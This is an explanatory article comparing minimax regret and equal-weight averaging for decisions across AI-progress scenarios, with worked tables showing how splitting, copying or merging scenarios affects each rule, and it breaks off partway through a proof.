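# Minimax regret, equal-weight averaging and the splitting of AI scenarios

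## Scenario tables, regret and equal weights

Minimax regret and equal-weight averaging are two rules for choosing between actions when nobody can say how likely the possible futures are. Both start from a table with a column for each future, a row for each action, and a number in each cell for how well that action turns out in that future. Equal-weight averaging picks the action with the highest average across its row. Minimax regret compares each action with the best action in each future, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued about such rules since the early 1950s. The argument matters in practice to people who plan for artificial intelligence (AI), because they often work from lists of possible futures, and somebody has to decide how to write the list.

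### Why planners list futures

Forecasts of AI progress disagree by decades. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports on experts who think that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises a survey from April and May 2026 that points to a much later date for a less demanding milestone, artificial general intelligence. The survey asked when most of its panel would agree that such AI exists, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people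 with strong records of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Past accuracy gives some reason to believe forecasters who expect faster progress, though it isn't decisive. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters and the general public most of all. The leaders of AI companies mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. The survey contains a small example of underestimation. Its panel forecast the longest software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were between three and four hours, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

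Some public bodies have set out several AI scenarios instead of picking one forecaster to plan around or blending all the forecasts into a single set of probabilities. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. They interviewed nine technical experts, found widely differing views and little confidence in any of them, and concluded that they could not rule out any of the four scenarios on the evidence. They attached no probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five scenarios and also does not assess their likelihood. The office argues that policymakers face "deep uncertainty", which more data or more calculation of probabilities will not remove, so departments do better to test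 their plans against several futures and see where they fail.

These lists reflect editorial choices as well as forecasts. For its original set in 2023, the office chose five large uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. A different panel, or a vote for six scenarios, would have produced a different list even if nobody's views about AI had changed.

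### The decision table

Trying a plan against five stories shows where the plan is weak, but an analyst needs a decision table to choose between plans. Each column is a scenario, one of the possible futures being considered (decision theorists say "state of nature"). Each row is an option, one of the strategies being compared. Each cell holds a payoff, a number for how good that option's result is in that scenario.

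The columns should form a partition, meaning that the scenarios do not overlap and together cover every possible future. Published scenario sets are not partitions. The Government Office for Science warns that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will mix elements of all of them, so an analyst must first rework them into separate columns. The analyst must also fix the list of scenarios in advance. Dominitz and Manski (2025) make this point in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* when they say that decision theory deals with known unknowns. They use "deep uncertainty" to describe a list of possibilities without probabilities. The Government Office for Science uses the phrase more broadly, to cover cases where even the range of possibilities is unknown, which a table cannot represent.

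In this invented example, a government is deciding how much to spend now on preparing for very capable AI. It can commit heavily (Prepare), commit in part and keep room to adjust (Hedge), or hold off (Wait). AI progress may speed up (Fast), continue steadily (Gradual) or stop near its present level (Plateau). The illustrative payoffs run from 0 to 100.

| Option | Fast | Gradual | Plateau |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
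| Prepare | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Hedge | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Wait | 10 | 55 | 70 |

Heavy preparation pays off handsomely if progress is fast and is mostly wasted money if it stops. Waiting has the opposite profile.

Before applying any rule, an analyst should remove dominated options. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski note that nearly everyone accepts this step. Here it removes nothing, because Prepare is best in Fast, Hedge in Gradual and Wait in Plateau, so the analyst still needs a rule to choose among the three.

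Both rules require more than a ranking of payoffs from best to worst, because they add or subtract payoffs and then compare the results across columns. A gap of 20 points in Fast has to matter as much as a gap of 20 points in Plateau. Adding the same amount to every payoff in a column, however, doesn't change either rule's choice. If the analyst decided that life under Plateau was better than first thought and raised all three payoffs there by 30, every average would rise by 10 and every gap within the column would stay the same.

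### Equal-weight averaging

Write $u(a,s)$ for the payoff of option $a$ in scenario $s$, and $n$ for the number of scenarios. Equal-weight averaging gives each scenario the weight $1/n$ and picks the option with the highest value of

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} u(a,s).$$

The equal-weight average for Prepare is (80 + 50 + 20)/3 = 50. For Hedge it is (60 + 60 + 50)/3, or about 56.7, and for Wait it is (10 + 55 + 70)/3 = 45. The rule picks Hedge because it has the highest average.

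Dividing by $n$ does not change the ranking, because every row has the same number of entries. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, omits the division and compares row totals. In this comparison, a future's influence on the result depends on how many columns it occupies.

The rule is often called the Laplace rule, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, states it in two steps. First, you give equal probability to each state for which you have no probability of your own. Then you choose the option with the greatest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of its payoffs. The first step is known as the principle of insufficient reason, or the principle of indifference. Gustafsson traces it to a paper Laplace published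 in 1774, while Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, traces it to Jacob Bernoulli in 1713.

Sinn's first example is a die. Nobody has grounds to expect one face over another, so each gets a probability of one sixth, and repeated throws confirm this. He adds that economic decisions rarely allow such a check. AI strategy doesn't allow it either, because nobody can rerun 2030 to see how often progress stalls. The equal weights in a scenario table therefore rest on an argument about what to do when there is no reason to favour any column, with no repeated trials to support them.

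### Minimax regret

The regret of an option in a scenario is the best payoff that any listed option gets there, minus the payoff of the option in question:

$$r(a,s) = \max_{b} u(b,s) - u(a,s).$$

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret over all scenarios, $R(a) = \max_{s} r(a,s)$, is smallest. In the invented table, the best payoffs are 80 in Fast, 60 in Gradual and 70 in Plateau. Each entry's regret is the best payoff in its column minus the entry.

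| Option | Fast | Gradual | Plateau | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepare | 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Hedge | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 70 | 5 | 0 | 70 |

Hedge wins again, because a government that chooses it will end up at most 20 points below the best it could have done with the three options, whichever scenario comes about. Prepare can leave it as much as 50 points short, and Wait as much as 70.

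Regret here means the distance from the best available result, not an emotion, so it depends on which options are on the list. Prepare's regret in Plateau is 50 because Wait scores 70 there. Without Wait, the best payoff in Plateau would be Hedge's 50, and Prepare's regret would drop to 30. In some tables, removing an option changes how the rule ranks the remaining ones, a property known as menu dependence. Sinn mentions the reliance on other options in a footnote and finds it unconvincing.

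He credits the rule to the economist Jürg Niehans and the American statistician Leonard Savage. Niehans (1948) wrote about how prices form under uncertain expectations in *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen*, published in a Swiss journal. Savage set out the rule in 1951 in a review of a book by Abraham Wald. Wald had studied the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst-case payoff. Savage thought this far too pessimistic.

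A small example shows what bothered him. Suppose one option yields 0 in a bad scenario and 100 in a good one, while a second yields 1 in both. Maximin selects the second, giving up a possible 100 to gain one point in the bad scenario. The largest regret is 1 for the first option and 99 for the second, so minimax regret selects the first. In the AI table, both rules select Hedge, whose worst payoff of 50 is the highest of any option. Also in 1951, the mathematician John Milnor compared rules of this family by the axioms they satisfy. His RAND Corporation memorandum, *Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951), began a line of work that still shapes the dispute.

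### Complete ignorance

The usual setting for both rules is complete ignorance, the assumption that nothing is known about which scenarios are more likely. Authors use the term in different senses. In Sinn's sense, a person knows the possible states but has no idea which is more likely. This requires a list of states, and equal weights are a natural way to express such ignorance.

Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, go further. They assume that no prior information singles out any state and that there is no fixed list of states. They grant that someone who insists on using probabilities can express complete ignorance only by making them all equal, but they take this as a reason to look outside probability theory. Their reasoning, as Maskin summarizes it, is that nature can be described in many ways, so many different lists can fit the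 same world. If the analyst is also ignorant of which list to use, the number of columns carries no information, and it is hard to see why a verdict should depend on it. Much of the disagreement over scenario lists is about whether the analyst is ignorant only of which listed state is true, or also of how the states should be listed.

People planning for AI are not completely ignorant of the probabilities, since the experts in the 2026 survey estimated them and Todd's scoring is evidence about which way such forecasts tend to miss. Dominitz and Manski suggest the word "nihilist" for a person who disregards credible information when making decisions. They are equally critical of "incredible certitude", a strong belief without a credible foundation. In AI planning, complete ignorance is a working assumption, made because the people involved cannot agree on probabilities or do not trust the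 ones they have. The official scenario sets should not be read as making that assumption. If a government office declines to estimate the likelihoods of its five scenarios, an analyst who gives them equal weight is adding a claim the office did not make, that they are equally likely.

### The same futures, listed differently

Hedge wins under both rules, but this result so far covers only one list of scenarios. Real scenario sets can be counted in more than one way. The Government Office for Science sorts its five scenarios into three trajectories. AI progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. Take-off therefore gets a weight of one fifth if an analyst weights the scenarios equally, but one third if the analyst weights the trajectories equally. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), builds five core scenarios from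 two questions (is progress fast or gradual, and is development in one actor's hands or spread across many?) and gives each two endings, making ten. Hobbs and colleagues attach two variants to each of their four scenarios.

Someone might likewise split Plateau in the invented table into two scenarios, one in which chips run short and one in which investors lose confidence, and find that every option has the same payoff in both. The table now has four columns, so equal-weight averaging raises the total weight on futures in which progress stops from a third to a half, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

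Dominitz and Manski observe that the chosen action can vary markedly with the list of states, and that abstract decision theory treats the choice of list as entirely subjective. They are mainly concerned with which possibilities are listed. The narrower question here is how the action chosen under each rule is affected when the possibilities stay the same and only their division into columns changes. Both rules lead to the same action in the original table, but they can lead to different actions when the columns are divided differently.

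A rule has partition invariance if splitting a scenario into copies never changes its verdict. In the debate between evidential and causal decision theory, the term instead means that a formula for expected utility gives an act the same value however one divides the states.

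## What splitting and merging scenarios do to each rule

Splitting a scenario into identical copies doesn't change how minimax regret ranks the options, but it can change how equal-weight averaging ranks them. This property of minimax regret is called partition invariance. Both results follow from the formulas in a few lines, and the derivations also show what happens when the copies are imperfect or when an analyst shortens the list of scenarios.

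### Exact copies

Suppose an analyst adds a scenario $t'$ that is a copy of a listed scenario $t$, so that $u(a,t') = u(a,t)$ for every option $a$. Regret in a column depends only on the payoffs in that column. The best payoff in $t'$ therefore equals the best payoff in $t$, and every option has the same regret in both. In the longer table, the largest regret of option $a$ is

$$R'(a) = \max\{R(a),\, r(a,t')\} = \max\{R(a),\, r(a,t)\} = R(a),$$

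because $R(a)$ was already at least as large as $r(a,t)$. A maximum ignores repeated entries: the largest of 0, 10 and 50 is 50, and so is the largest of 0, 10, 50 and 50. The argument holds for any number of copies, and it also runs backwards, so deleting a copy changes nothing. Milnor called this property column duplication. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, explain it as the requirement that describing the states in greater detail, without changing any outcome, should leave preferences as they were.

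An average, by contrast, counts every entry. If a table has $n$ scenarios and the analyst lists one of them $k$ times in all, there are now $n+k-1$ columns. The repeated scenario's weight rises from $1/n$ to

$$\frac{k}{n+k-1},$$

and the weight of each other scenario falls to $1/(n+k-1)$. With three scenarios to start from, the repeated one has three fifths of the weight at three listings and five sevenths at five.

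In the invented AI table, three listings are enough to change the choice in either direction.

| Scenarios listed | Prepare, average | Hedge, average | Wait, average | Equal-weight choice | Minimax regret choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Each once | 50 | 56.7 | 45 | Hedge | Hedge |
| Fast three times | 62 | 58 | 31 | Prepare | Hedge |
| Plateau three times | 38 | 54 | 55 | Wait | Hedge |

The largest regrets are the same in all three rows.

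The number of listings needed for a change comes from the row totals. Let $L$ be the current winner's lead over a rival in the original totals, and let $g$ be the number of points by which the rival beats the winner in the repeated scenario. Each extra listing cuts the lead by $g$, so after $k$ listings it stands at $L-(k-1)g$, and the rival overtakes when

$$k > 1 + \frac{L}{g}.$$

Under equal-weight averaging, Hedge totals 170 and Prepare totals 150. Prepare scores 20 points more than Hedge in Fast, so listing Fast twice produces a tie at an average of 57.5, and listing it three times puts Prepare ahead. Hedge's total is 35 points higher than Wait's, but Wait scores 20 points more than Hedge in Plateau. They would tie at 2.75 listings of Plateau, so listing it three times puts Wait ahead. Repeating Gradual never changes the choice, because Hedge is the best option there.

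A single split is sometimes enough to reverse the order of the averages. In an example from Gustafsson, one option yields 8 in one state and 2 in another, while its rival yields 1 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4. Here $L$ is 2 and $g$ is 5, so splitting the second state in two changes the averages to 4 and 5. The largest regrets stay at 5 and 7.

Equal-weight averaging can change its choice when a scenario is split by a detail irrelevant to the decision. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) gives the example of an investor choosing among stocks under three economic scenarios. Averaging favours the fourth stock, with 41 against 40.3 for the second. The first scenario is then split according to whether there is life on Mars, which has no effect on any payoff. The second stock now averages 42.5 and the fourth 36.25. If the investor later learns that there is no life on Mars,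 one of the two new scenarios is ruled out and averaging favours the fourth stock again. Minimax regret picks the second stock whether or not the scenario is split.

Under equal-weight averaging, an analyst can give scenarios any fractional weights by repeating each one as many times as needed. For example, listing three scenarios five, three and two times gives them weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. Each option in the AI table is the sole best in some scenario, so repeating that scenario enough times will give the option the best average.

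Copying scenarios cannot always make averaging agree with minimax regret, as an example in Anderson and Zachary's *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows. Across three scenarios, option x has costs of 4, 3 and 3, option y has costs of 0, 5 and 2, and option z has costs of 5, 0 and 0. The lowest cost in each scenario is 0, so the costs are also the regrets. Minimax regret picks x, but averaging never does, whatever the weights. For x to do as well as z, the first scenario needs at least three quarters of the weight, and then y costs at most 1.25 on average while x costs at least 3.75. Anderson and Zachary use the example to argue against the idea that minimax rules should behave much like equal weighting because they treat all scenarios alike.

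### Near-copies

Two versions of a scenario will seldom have exactly the same payoffs. In a near-copy of a scenario, every option's payoff is within a small amount $e$ of its payoff in the original. Adding near-copies does not change which option minimax regret selects, as long as $e$ is below a limit that an analyst can calculate.

If no payoff changes by more than $e$, the best payoff in a column also changes by at most $e$, because no option can end up more than $e$ above the old best and the option that was best can't end up more than $e$ below it. Regret is the best payoff minus the option's own payoff, and these can change by $e$ in opposite directions, so regret changes by at most $2e$. The largest regret also changes by at most $2e$, because a maximum can't change by more than the entry that changes most.

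Suppose option $a$ has a smaller largest regret than option $b$. If the variants replace the original scenarios, $a$'s largest regret may rise by as much as $2e$ while $b$'s falls by as much as $2e$, so the ranking holds if the gap between them exceeds $4e$. If the originals stay on the list, adding the variants cannot lower $b$'s largest regret, so a gap above $2e$ is enough.

The largest regret is 20 for Hedge, 50 for Prepare and 70 for Wait. Because Hedge leads Prepare by 30 points, it stays ahead if the variants replace the originals and differ from them by less than 7.5 points, or if the originals remain and the variants differ by less than 15. These margins are fairly wide on a scale from 0 to 100, but an analyst scoring AI strategies could easily be wrong by 7.5 points.

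Neither limit can be relaxed for this table. If Fast is replaced by a variant with payoffs of 87.5 for Prepare and 52.5 for Hedge, and Plateau by one with payoffs of 27.5 for Prepare and 62.5 for Wait, Hedge and Prepare tie with largest regrets of 35, although no payoff has moved by more than 7.5. If the originals stay, adding one variant of Fast with payoffs of 95 for Prepare and 45 for Hedge raises Hedge's largest regret to 50, equal to Prepare's. The gap can shrink by the full $4e$ only if payoffs change in at least two scenarios. When variants replace only one scenario, the gap shrinks by at most $2e$, because both options' regrets in a column are measured from the same best payoff, which cancels out of the difference.

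When the gap between two options' largest regrets is narrow, adding a slight variant of a scenario can change which one minimax regret picks. In Denœux's investment example, the second stock's largest regret is 26 and the fourth's is 27, so minimax regret picks the second. Adding exact copies of a scenario cannot change that order. But if the investor adds a variant of the second scenario in which only the third stock's payoff changes, from 96 to 97.5, the second stock's largest regret rises to 27.5 and minimax regret picks the fourth. An analyst who reports a minimax regret choice should also report the gap, because the choice alone doesn't show how much the scenarios can vary before it changes.

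As the variants become more alike, their effect on minimax regret shrinks to zero. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) proves a related result for statistical problems in which the unknown quantity can take any value in a continuous range. Replacing the range with a grid of points makes the calculation manageable. If regret varies continuously, the smallest achievable maximum regret on the grid gets arbitrarily close to its value on the full range as the grid gets finer. A very fine grid is a large collection of near-copies, and crowding more of them into one part of the range does no harm, whereas under equal weights it would pull the result towards that part.

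Near-copies of a scenario shift weight in an equal-weight average as much as exact copies do. Adding two near-copies of Fast to the AI table puts the averages within $e$ of 62, 58 and 31. As $e$ shrinks, the averages approach those figures rather than the original 50, 56.7 and 45.

One possible fix is to let similar scenarios share their weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) study this in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* for benchmarks that average an AI model's scores over many tasks, where adding near-identical tasks favours the models that are good at them. Their method requires the user to supply a measure of how far apart any two tasks are. They point out that existing rules for handling exact copies guarantee nothing once a copy contains a little noise.

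They also show that two attractive requirements conflict. A cluster of near-copies should together receive the weight of a single item, and the near-copies should receive nearly equal weights. If there is one isolated item and a cluster of three, the cluster gets half the weight. When the three are equally far from one another, each gets a sixth. When two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the pair counts as one item, so its members get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. If the whole cluster then shrinks until its three items are almost identical, those unequal weights remain. Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep nearly equal weights for near-copies and accept a weaker rule about clusters, under which adding a near-copy hardly affects the weights of distant items. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that similarity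 comes in degrees, while sharing is easy to define only when two items either count as the same or do not. An analyst who wants to protect equal weights from near-copies must therefore choose a measure of the distance between scenarios, which minimax regret does not need.

Minimax regret also ignores some scenarios that are not copies of others. Adding a scenario changes nothing if it gives no option a regret above that option's existing largest regret. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, found this in National Grid's 2015 advice on how much generating capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20, which used five main scenarios and 14 variants. Treating capacity as a continuous choice, Zachary calculated a minimax regret answer of 47.8 gigawatts (GW), which depended on only two variants, one with low demand and one with cold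 weather. The other 17 scenarios could change without affecting the answer, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

The equal-weight answer was 47.7 GW over the five main scenarios and 48.0 GW over all 19. Dropping one of the main five, a government reference scenario, also raised the answer from 47.7 to 48.0 GW. Zachary considers these differences insignificant and attributes the agreement partly to the scenarios being spaced fairly evenly between the extremes. So a longer list does not always distort an average much. He worries that the two scenarios that determined the minimax regret answer were relatively minor, and he urges great care in defining them.

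### Merging

An analyst who merges two scenarios has to fill in the new column somehow, and the obvious way is to average the old payoffs. Say the merged column gives weight $q$ to scenario $s$ and $1-q$ to scenario $t$. Then option $a$'s regret in it is

$$\max_b\,[q\,u(b,s)+(1-q)\,u(b,t)] - [q\,u(a,s)+(1-q)\,u(a,t)].$$

Option $a$'s regret in the merged scenario is at most $q\,r(a,s)+(1-q)\,r(a,t)$, because no single option can have a higher average payoff than choosing the best option in each scenario. This weighted average is at most the larger of the two regrets. So merging scenarios by averaging their payoffs never raises an option's largest regret and can lower it.

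Each step of the proof corresponds to something the merged table leaves out. When different options are best in the two scenarios, part of every option's regret comes from not knowing which scenario will occur. The merged column has only one best option, so it doesn't show this conflict. Merging also averages a large shortfall in one scenario with a small one in the other, so the merged shortfall is smaller than the large one.

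Suppose the analyst merges Gradual and Plateau half and half into a single scenario, Not fast.

| Option | Fast | Not fast | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepare | 80 | 35 | 27.5 | 57.5 |
| Hedge | 60 | 55 | 20 | 57.5 |
| Wait | 10 | 62.5 | 70 | 36.25 |

Merging Gradual and Plateau cuts Prepare's largest regret from 50 to 27.5, although preparing heavily for a plateau is as wasteful as before. Hedge is still the minimax-regret choice, but the gap between its largest regret and Prepare's shrinks from 30 to 7.5. Under equal-weight averaging, Hedge and Prepare tie at 57.5, as they did when the analyst listed Fast twice, because both edits give Fast half the weight and Gradual and Plateau a quarter each.

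Merging Fast and Plateau with equal weights hides far more regret. The merged payoffs are 50 for Prepare, 55 for Hedge and 40 for Wait. Hedge is now the best option in both columns, so its largest regret is zero, while Prepare's is 10 and Wait's is 15. The decision looks almost risk-free because the merged column averages two futures, but no government will face that average. Hedge still falls 20 points short of the best option whether progress is fast or stops.

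The harm comes from deleting the original columns. If the analyst kept Fast and Plateau and added their average as a fourth scenario, no option's largest regret would change, by the same inequality.

The weights used in the merge can also decide the result. If the merge puts weight $q$ on Gradual and $1-q$ on Plateau, and Fast is unchanged, Hedge's largest regret is 20 for every $q$, because it comes from Fast. Prepare's regret in the merged column is $50-45q$ for $q$ up to 0.8 and $30-20q$ above that, because Hedge then replaces Wait as the best option in that column.

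| Weight on Gradual | Prepare, largest regret | Hedge, largest regret | Prepare, average | Hedge, average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 55 |
| 1/2 | 27.5 | 20 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| 2/3 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 65 | 60 |

Equal-weight averaging switches from Hedge to Prepare once Gradual has more than half of the merged weight. Minimax regret switches once Gradual has more than two thirds, so the two rules disagree between those points. If Gradual alone represents both slower futures, both rules pick Prepare, by 5 points in the average and 10 points in maximum regret.

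When all the scenarios are merged into one, minimax regret becomes averaging, because the option with the smallest regret is the one with the highest average payoff under the merging weights. Operations researchers do this deliberately, since finding the best route or schedule across many scenarios can take too long to compute. *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction and Scenario Approximation for Robust Optimization* (2024) describes averaging all the scenarios as a long-standing approximation, with a guarantee that weakens in proportion to the number of scenarios.

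Chassein and Goerigk (2016), in *On Scenario Aggregation to Approximate Robust Optimization Problems*, merge scenarios in pairs instead. If the aim is to minimise the worst cost, the solution chosen after one round of pairing has a worst cost of at most twice the lowest achievable. This guarantee fails for regret. In their example, a traveller chooses among routes under four scenarios for travel costs, and the middle route minimises the largest regret, at 1. After the scenarios are averaged in two pairs, the top route also appears to have a largest regret of 1 and can be chosen as optimal, although its largest regret under the original four scenarios is 4.

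They repair this by averaging the regrets instead of the payoffs, so that each option is still compared with the best one in each original scenario. For the merge of Fast and Plateau, this gives regrets of 25 for Prepare, 20 for Hedge and 35 for Wait, and Hedge's 20-point exposure is visible again. It also restores the factor of two, because regrets are never negative and the larger of two therefore cannot exceed twice their average. The dilution remains, though. In the half-and-half merge of Gradual and Plateau, Prepare's averaged regret is 30 instead of its true 50, and if Gradual gets more than three quarters of the weight, minimax regret still switches to Prepare.

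Merging similar scenarios is safer than merging dissimilar ones. Chassein and Goerigk tested their method on 1,000 random route-finding problems with 16 scenarios each, judging the results by worst cost. At intermediate levels of merging, pairing similar scenarios gave better routes than pairing them in the order listed, and the losses were far below the theoretical limits. The near-copy bound supports the same advice for regret. If two scenarios differ by at most $e$ for every option, their average is within $e$ of both, so merging them lowers an option's largest regret by at most $2e$. Gradual and Plateau are far apart by this measure, since Prepare scores 30 points more in one than in the other.

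### The probabilities inside a merge

The weight $q$ is a probability, even if the analyst doesn't call it one. Merging Gradual and Plateau with equal weights treats them as equally likely if progress is not fast. Two analysts could both say they use minimax regret because nobody knows the probabilities, yet recommend different options because one gave Gradual a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.7. An analyst who writes a single slower-progress scenario without explicit averaging still has to choose its payoffs, and payoffs close to those of Gradual have much the same effect as a $q$ close to 1.

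Anderson and Zachary describe a way to state such probabilities openly. The planner groups scenarios around a few core ones and sets probabilities, or limits on them, within each group but not between groups. If the probabilities within groups are fixed, the planner calculates each option's expected regret in every group and chooses the option whose largest expected regret is smallest. Anderson and Zachary see this as an attractive compromise because more scenarios contribute to the result. It also makes the value of $q$ explicit, so critics can dispute it.

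British electricity planning has moved in this direction. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) still uses minimax regret, under the name Least-Worst Regret, to advise on how much capacity to buy. In 2025 it added a premium of 0.4 GW to the rule's result for the auction held a year before delivery. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2025* (2025) supported this departure from past practice as a way to keep to the government's established level of caution. NESO added 0.4 GW again the next year, within a recommended total of 5.0 GW. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) attributes the need for a premium to a method that relies more on simulated probabilities and lists fewer scenarios and variants. This change went beyond merging columns, but one would expect a loss of caution when extreme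 cases move out of the list and into an average. The panel wants a more formal basis for setting the premium.

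## The case for a rule that ignores copied scenarios

Splitting Plateau into a chip shortage and a loss of investor confidence raised the equal weight on a halt in AI progress from one third to one half. Suppose two planners both say they have no idea which future is more likely, but one uses the original list and the other uses the split one. Equal weighting would lead them to put different weights on a halt, so one third can't simply be the right figure for a person with no information. The case for ignoring copies starts from this mismatch.

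### Ignorance of the odds and of the list

Equal weights give no state what Arrow and Hurwicz call a "distinguished position" as long as the list of states is fixed. But if somebody splits Plateau, a halt in progress outweighs each of the other futures only because it appears on the list more than once. Arrow and Hurwicz avoid this by not assuming a fixed list.

Maskin reviews the properties that economists have wanted from a decision rule and finds that most of them, however reasonable, have nothing to do with ignorance. Two that do are symmetry, meaning that the names and order of the scenarios should not matter, and the requirement that deleting repeated states should not change the choice. He writes of the deletion requirement that "more than any other property, it captures the idea of complete ignorance". The same paper also offers a new set of axioms for equal weights, so he is not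 arguing for only one side.

A planner who accepts symmetry can still be certain that the list of states is right, and equal weights suit that planner. The requirement about repeated states extends the ignorance to the list itself. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that ignorance of the probabilities and ignorance of the list belong together. He asks how a person can be so sure of the set of states while knowing nothing about how likely any of them is. In his view, the principle of insufficient reason fails because it treats the list as beyond revision, and so does any other method that derives probabilities from the list alone. Scientists revise their lists of possibilities as they learn, and he thinks people rarely know the correct list even in simple problems. According to Gustafsson, Binmore asks in an earlier book, *Rational Decisions*, why a completely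 ignorant person should accept a principle that turns duplicated states into separate, equally probable ones.

This fits AI planning fairly well, because scenario lists such as the Government Office for Science's depend partly on editorial choices.

Anyone can split any scenario by adding a further detail, as Denœux's investor did with life on Mars. The second planner knows that progress can stop in two ways, but it can also speed up in more than one way, and she hasn't listed those. Finding two routes to a halt makes a halt more probable only if she had overlooked one of them or has some idea how likely each is, and a planner who is wholly ignorant of the odds has no such idea. Sinn and the statistician Herman Chernoff defend equal weights with axioms of their own.

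### Milnor's axioms

To choose between rules, Milnor asked which general requirements, or axioms, each of them satisfies. Besides equal-weight averaging, maximin and minimax regret, he considered a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz had introduced in February 1951. The Hurwicz rule scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs:

$$H(a) = \alpha \max_{s} u(a,s) + (1-\alpha)\min_{s} u(a,s).$$

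The planner chooses $\alpha$, a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the rule is the same as maximin, so the table below is for $\alpha > 0$.

| Axiom | In plain words | Equal weights | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the options, with no gaps or cycles | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | Relabelling options or scenarios changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
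| Domination | An option that is better in every scenario ranks higher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | Tiny changes in payoffs never cause an outright reversal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convexity | A coin toss between two tied options ranks at least as high as either | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every payoff in one scenario changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes |
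| Row adjunction | Adding an option does not change how the existing options rank | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Column duplication | Adding a copy of a scenario changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |

Convexity is the least familiar of these. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, explain it as not minding a coin toss between two acceptable options. The Hurwicz rule violates convexity because a coin toss can lower the best payoff without raising the worst. Suppose one option has payoffs of 100, 0 and 0 in three scenarios and another has 0, 100 and 0. A coin toss between them has expected payoffs of 50, 50 and 0, so the best payoff has halved and the worst is still zero.

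Column linearity matters to anyone who thinks a choice should depend only on how the options' payoffs differ within each scenario. In the AI table, maximin picks Hedge. If every payoff in Fast were 60 points higher, the worst payoffs would be 20 for Prepare, 50 for Hedge and 55 for Wait. Maximin would then switch to Wait, even though the differences between the options would be the same as before in every scenario. Minimax regret and equal-weight averaging would both still pick Hedge.

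No rule can satisfy all eight axioms. Milnor proved, in a theorem that Maskin restates, that equal-weight averaging is the only rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry, domination, row adjunction and column linearity. But averaging violates column duplication, which requires that copying a scenario make no difference. A planner who insists on column duplication must therefore give up one of those five axioms, realistically column linearity or row adjunction. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule give up column linearity, while minimax regret gives up row adjunction.

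People who want to ignore copies disagree about which of the two to drop. Gustafsson reports that Binmore treats row adjunction as indispensable, a standard that rules out minimax regret. Arrow and Hurwicz also keep row adjunction. Their arguments about ignorance support column duplication but do not by themselves lead to minimax regret.

### When only the best and worst payoffs count

In 1951 Hurwicz proved a first version of a surprising result about rules that keep row adjunction, and he and Arrow later published a tidier one. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (Pettigrew, 2020) gives a simplified proof for three scenarios. Pettigrew assumes a single fixed ranking of options, so the order of any two never depends on what else is available. The ranking must satisfy symmetry, partition invariance (which he calls coarse-graining invariance) and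 weak dominance. Weak dominance means that an option at least as good in every scenario ranks at least as high, and an option better in every scenario ranks strictly higher.

In the AI table, for example, Prepare scores 80 in Fast, 50 in Gradual and 20 in Plateau. Under these assumptions, the 50 does not affect Prepare's rank. The proof requires three more invented options, here called Early, Late and Broad.

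1. Start with only two scenarios, Fast and Not fast. Early pays 80 and 20, and Late pays 20 and 80. Swapping the two scenarios turns one option into the other, so by symmetry they tie.
2. Split Not fast into Gradual and Plateau. Early now pays 80, 20 and 20, while Late pays 20, 80 and 80. Neither option distinguishes between the two new scenarios, so by partition invariance they still tie.
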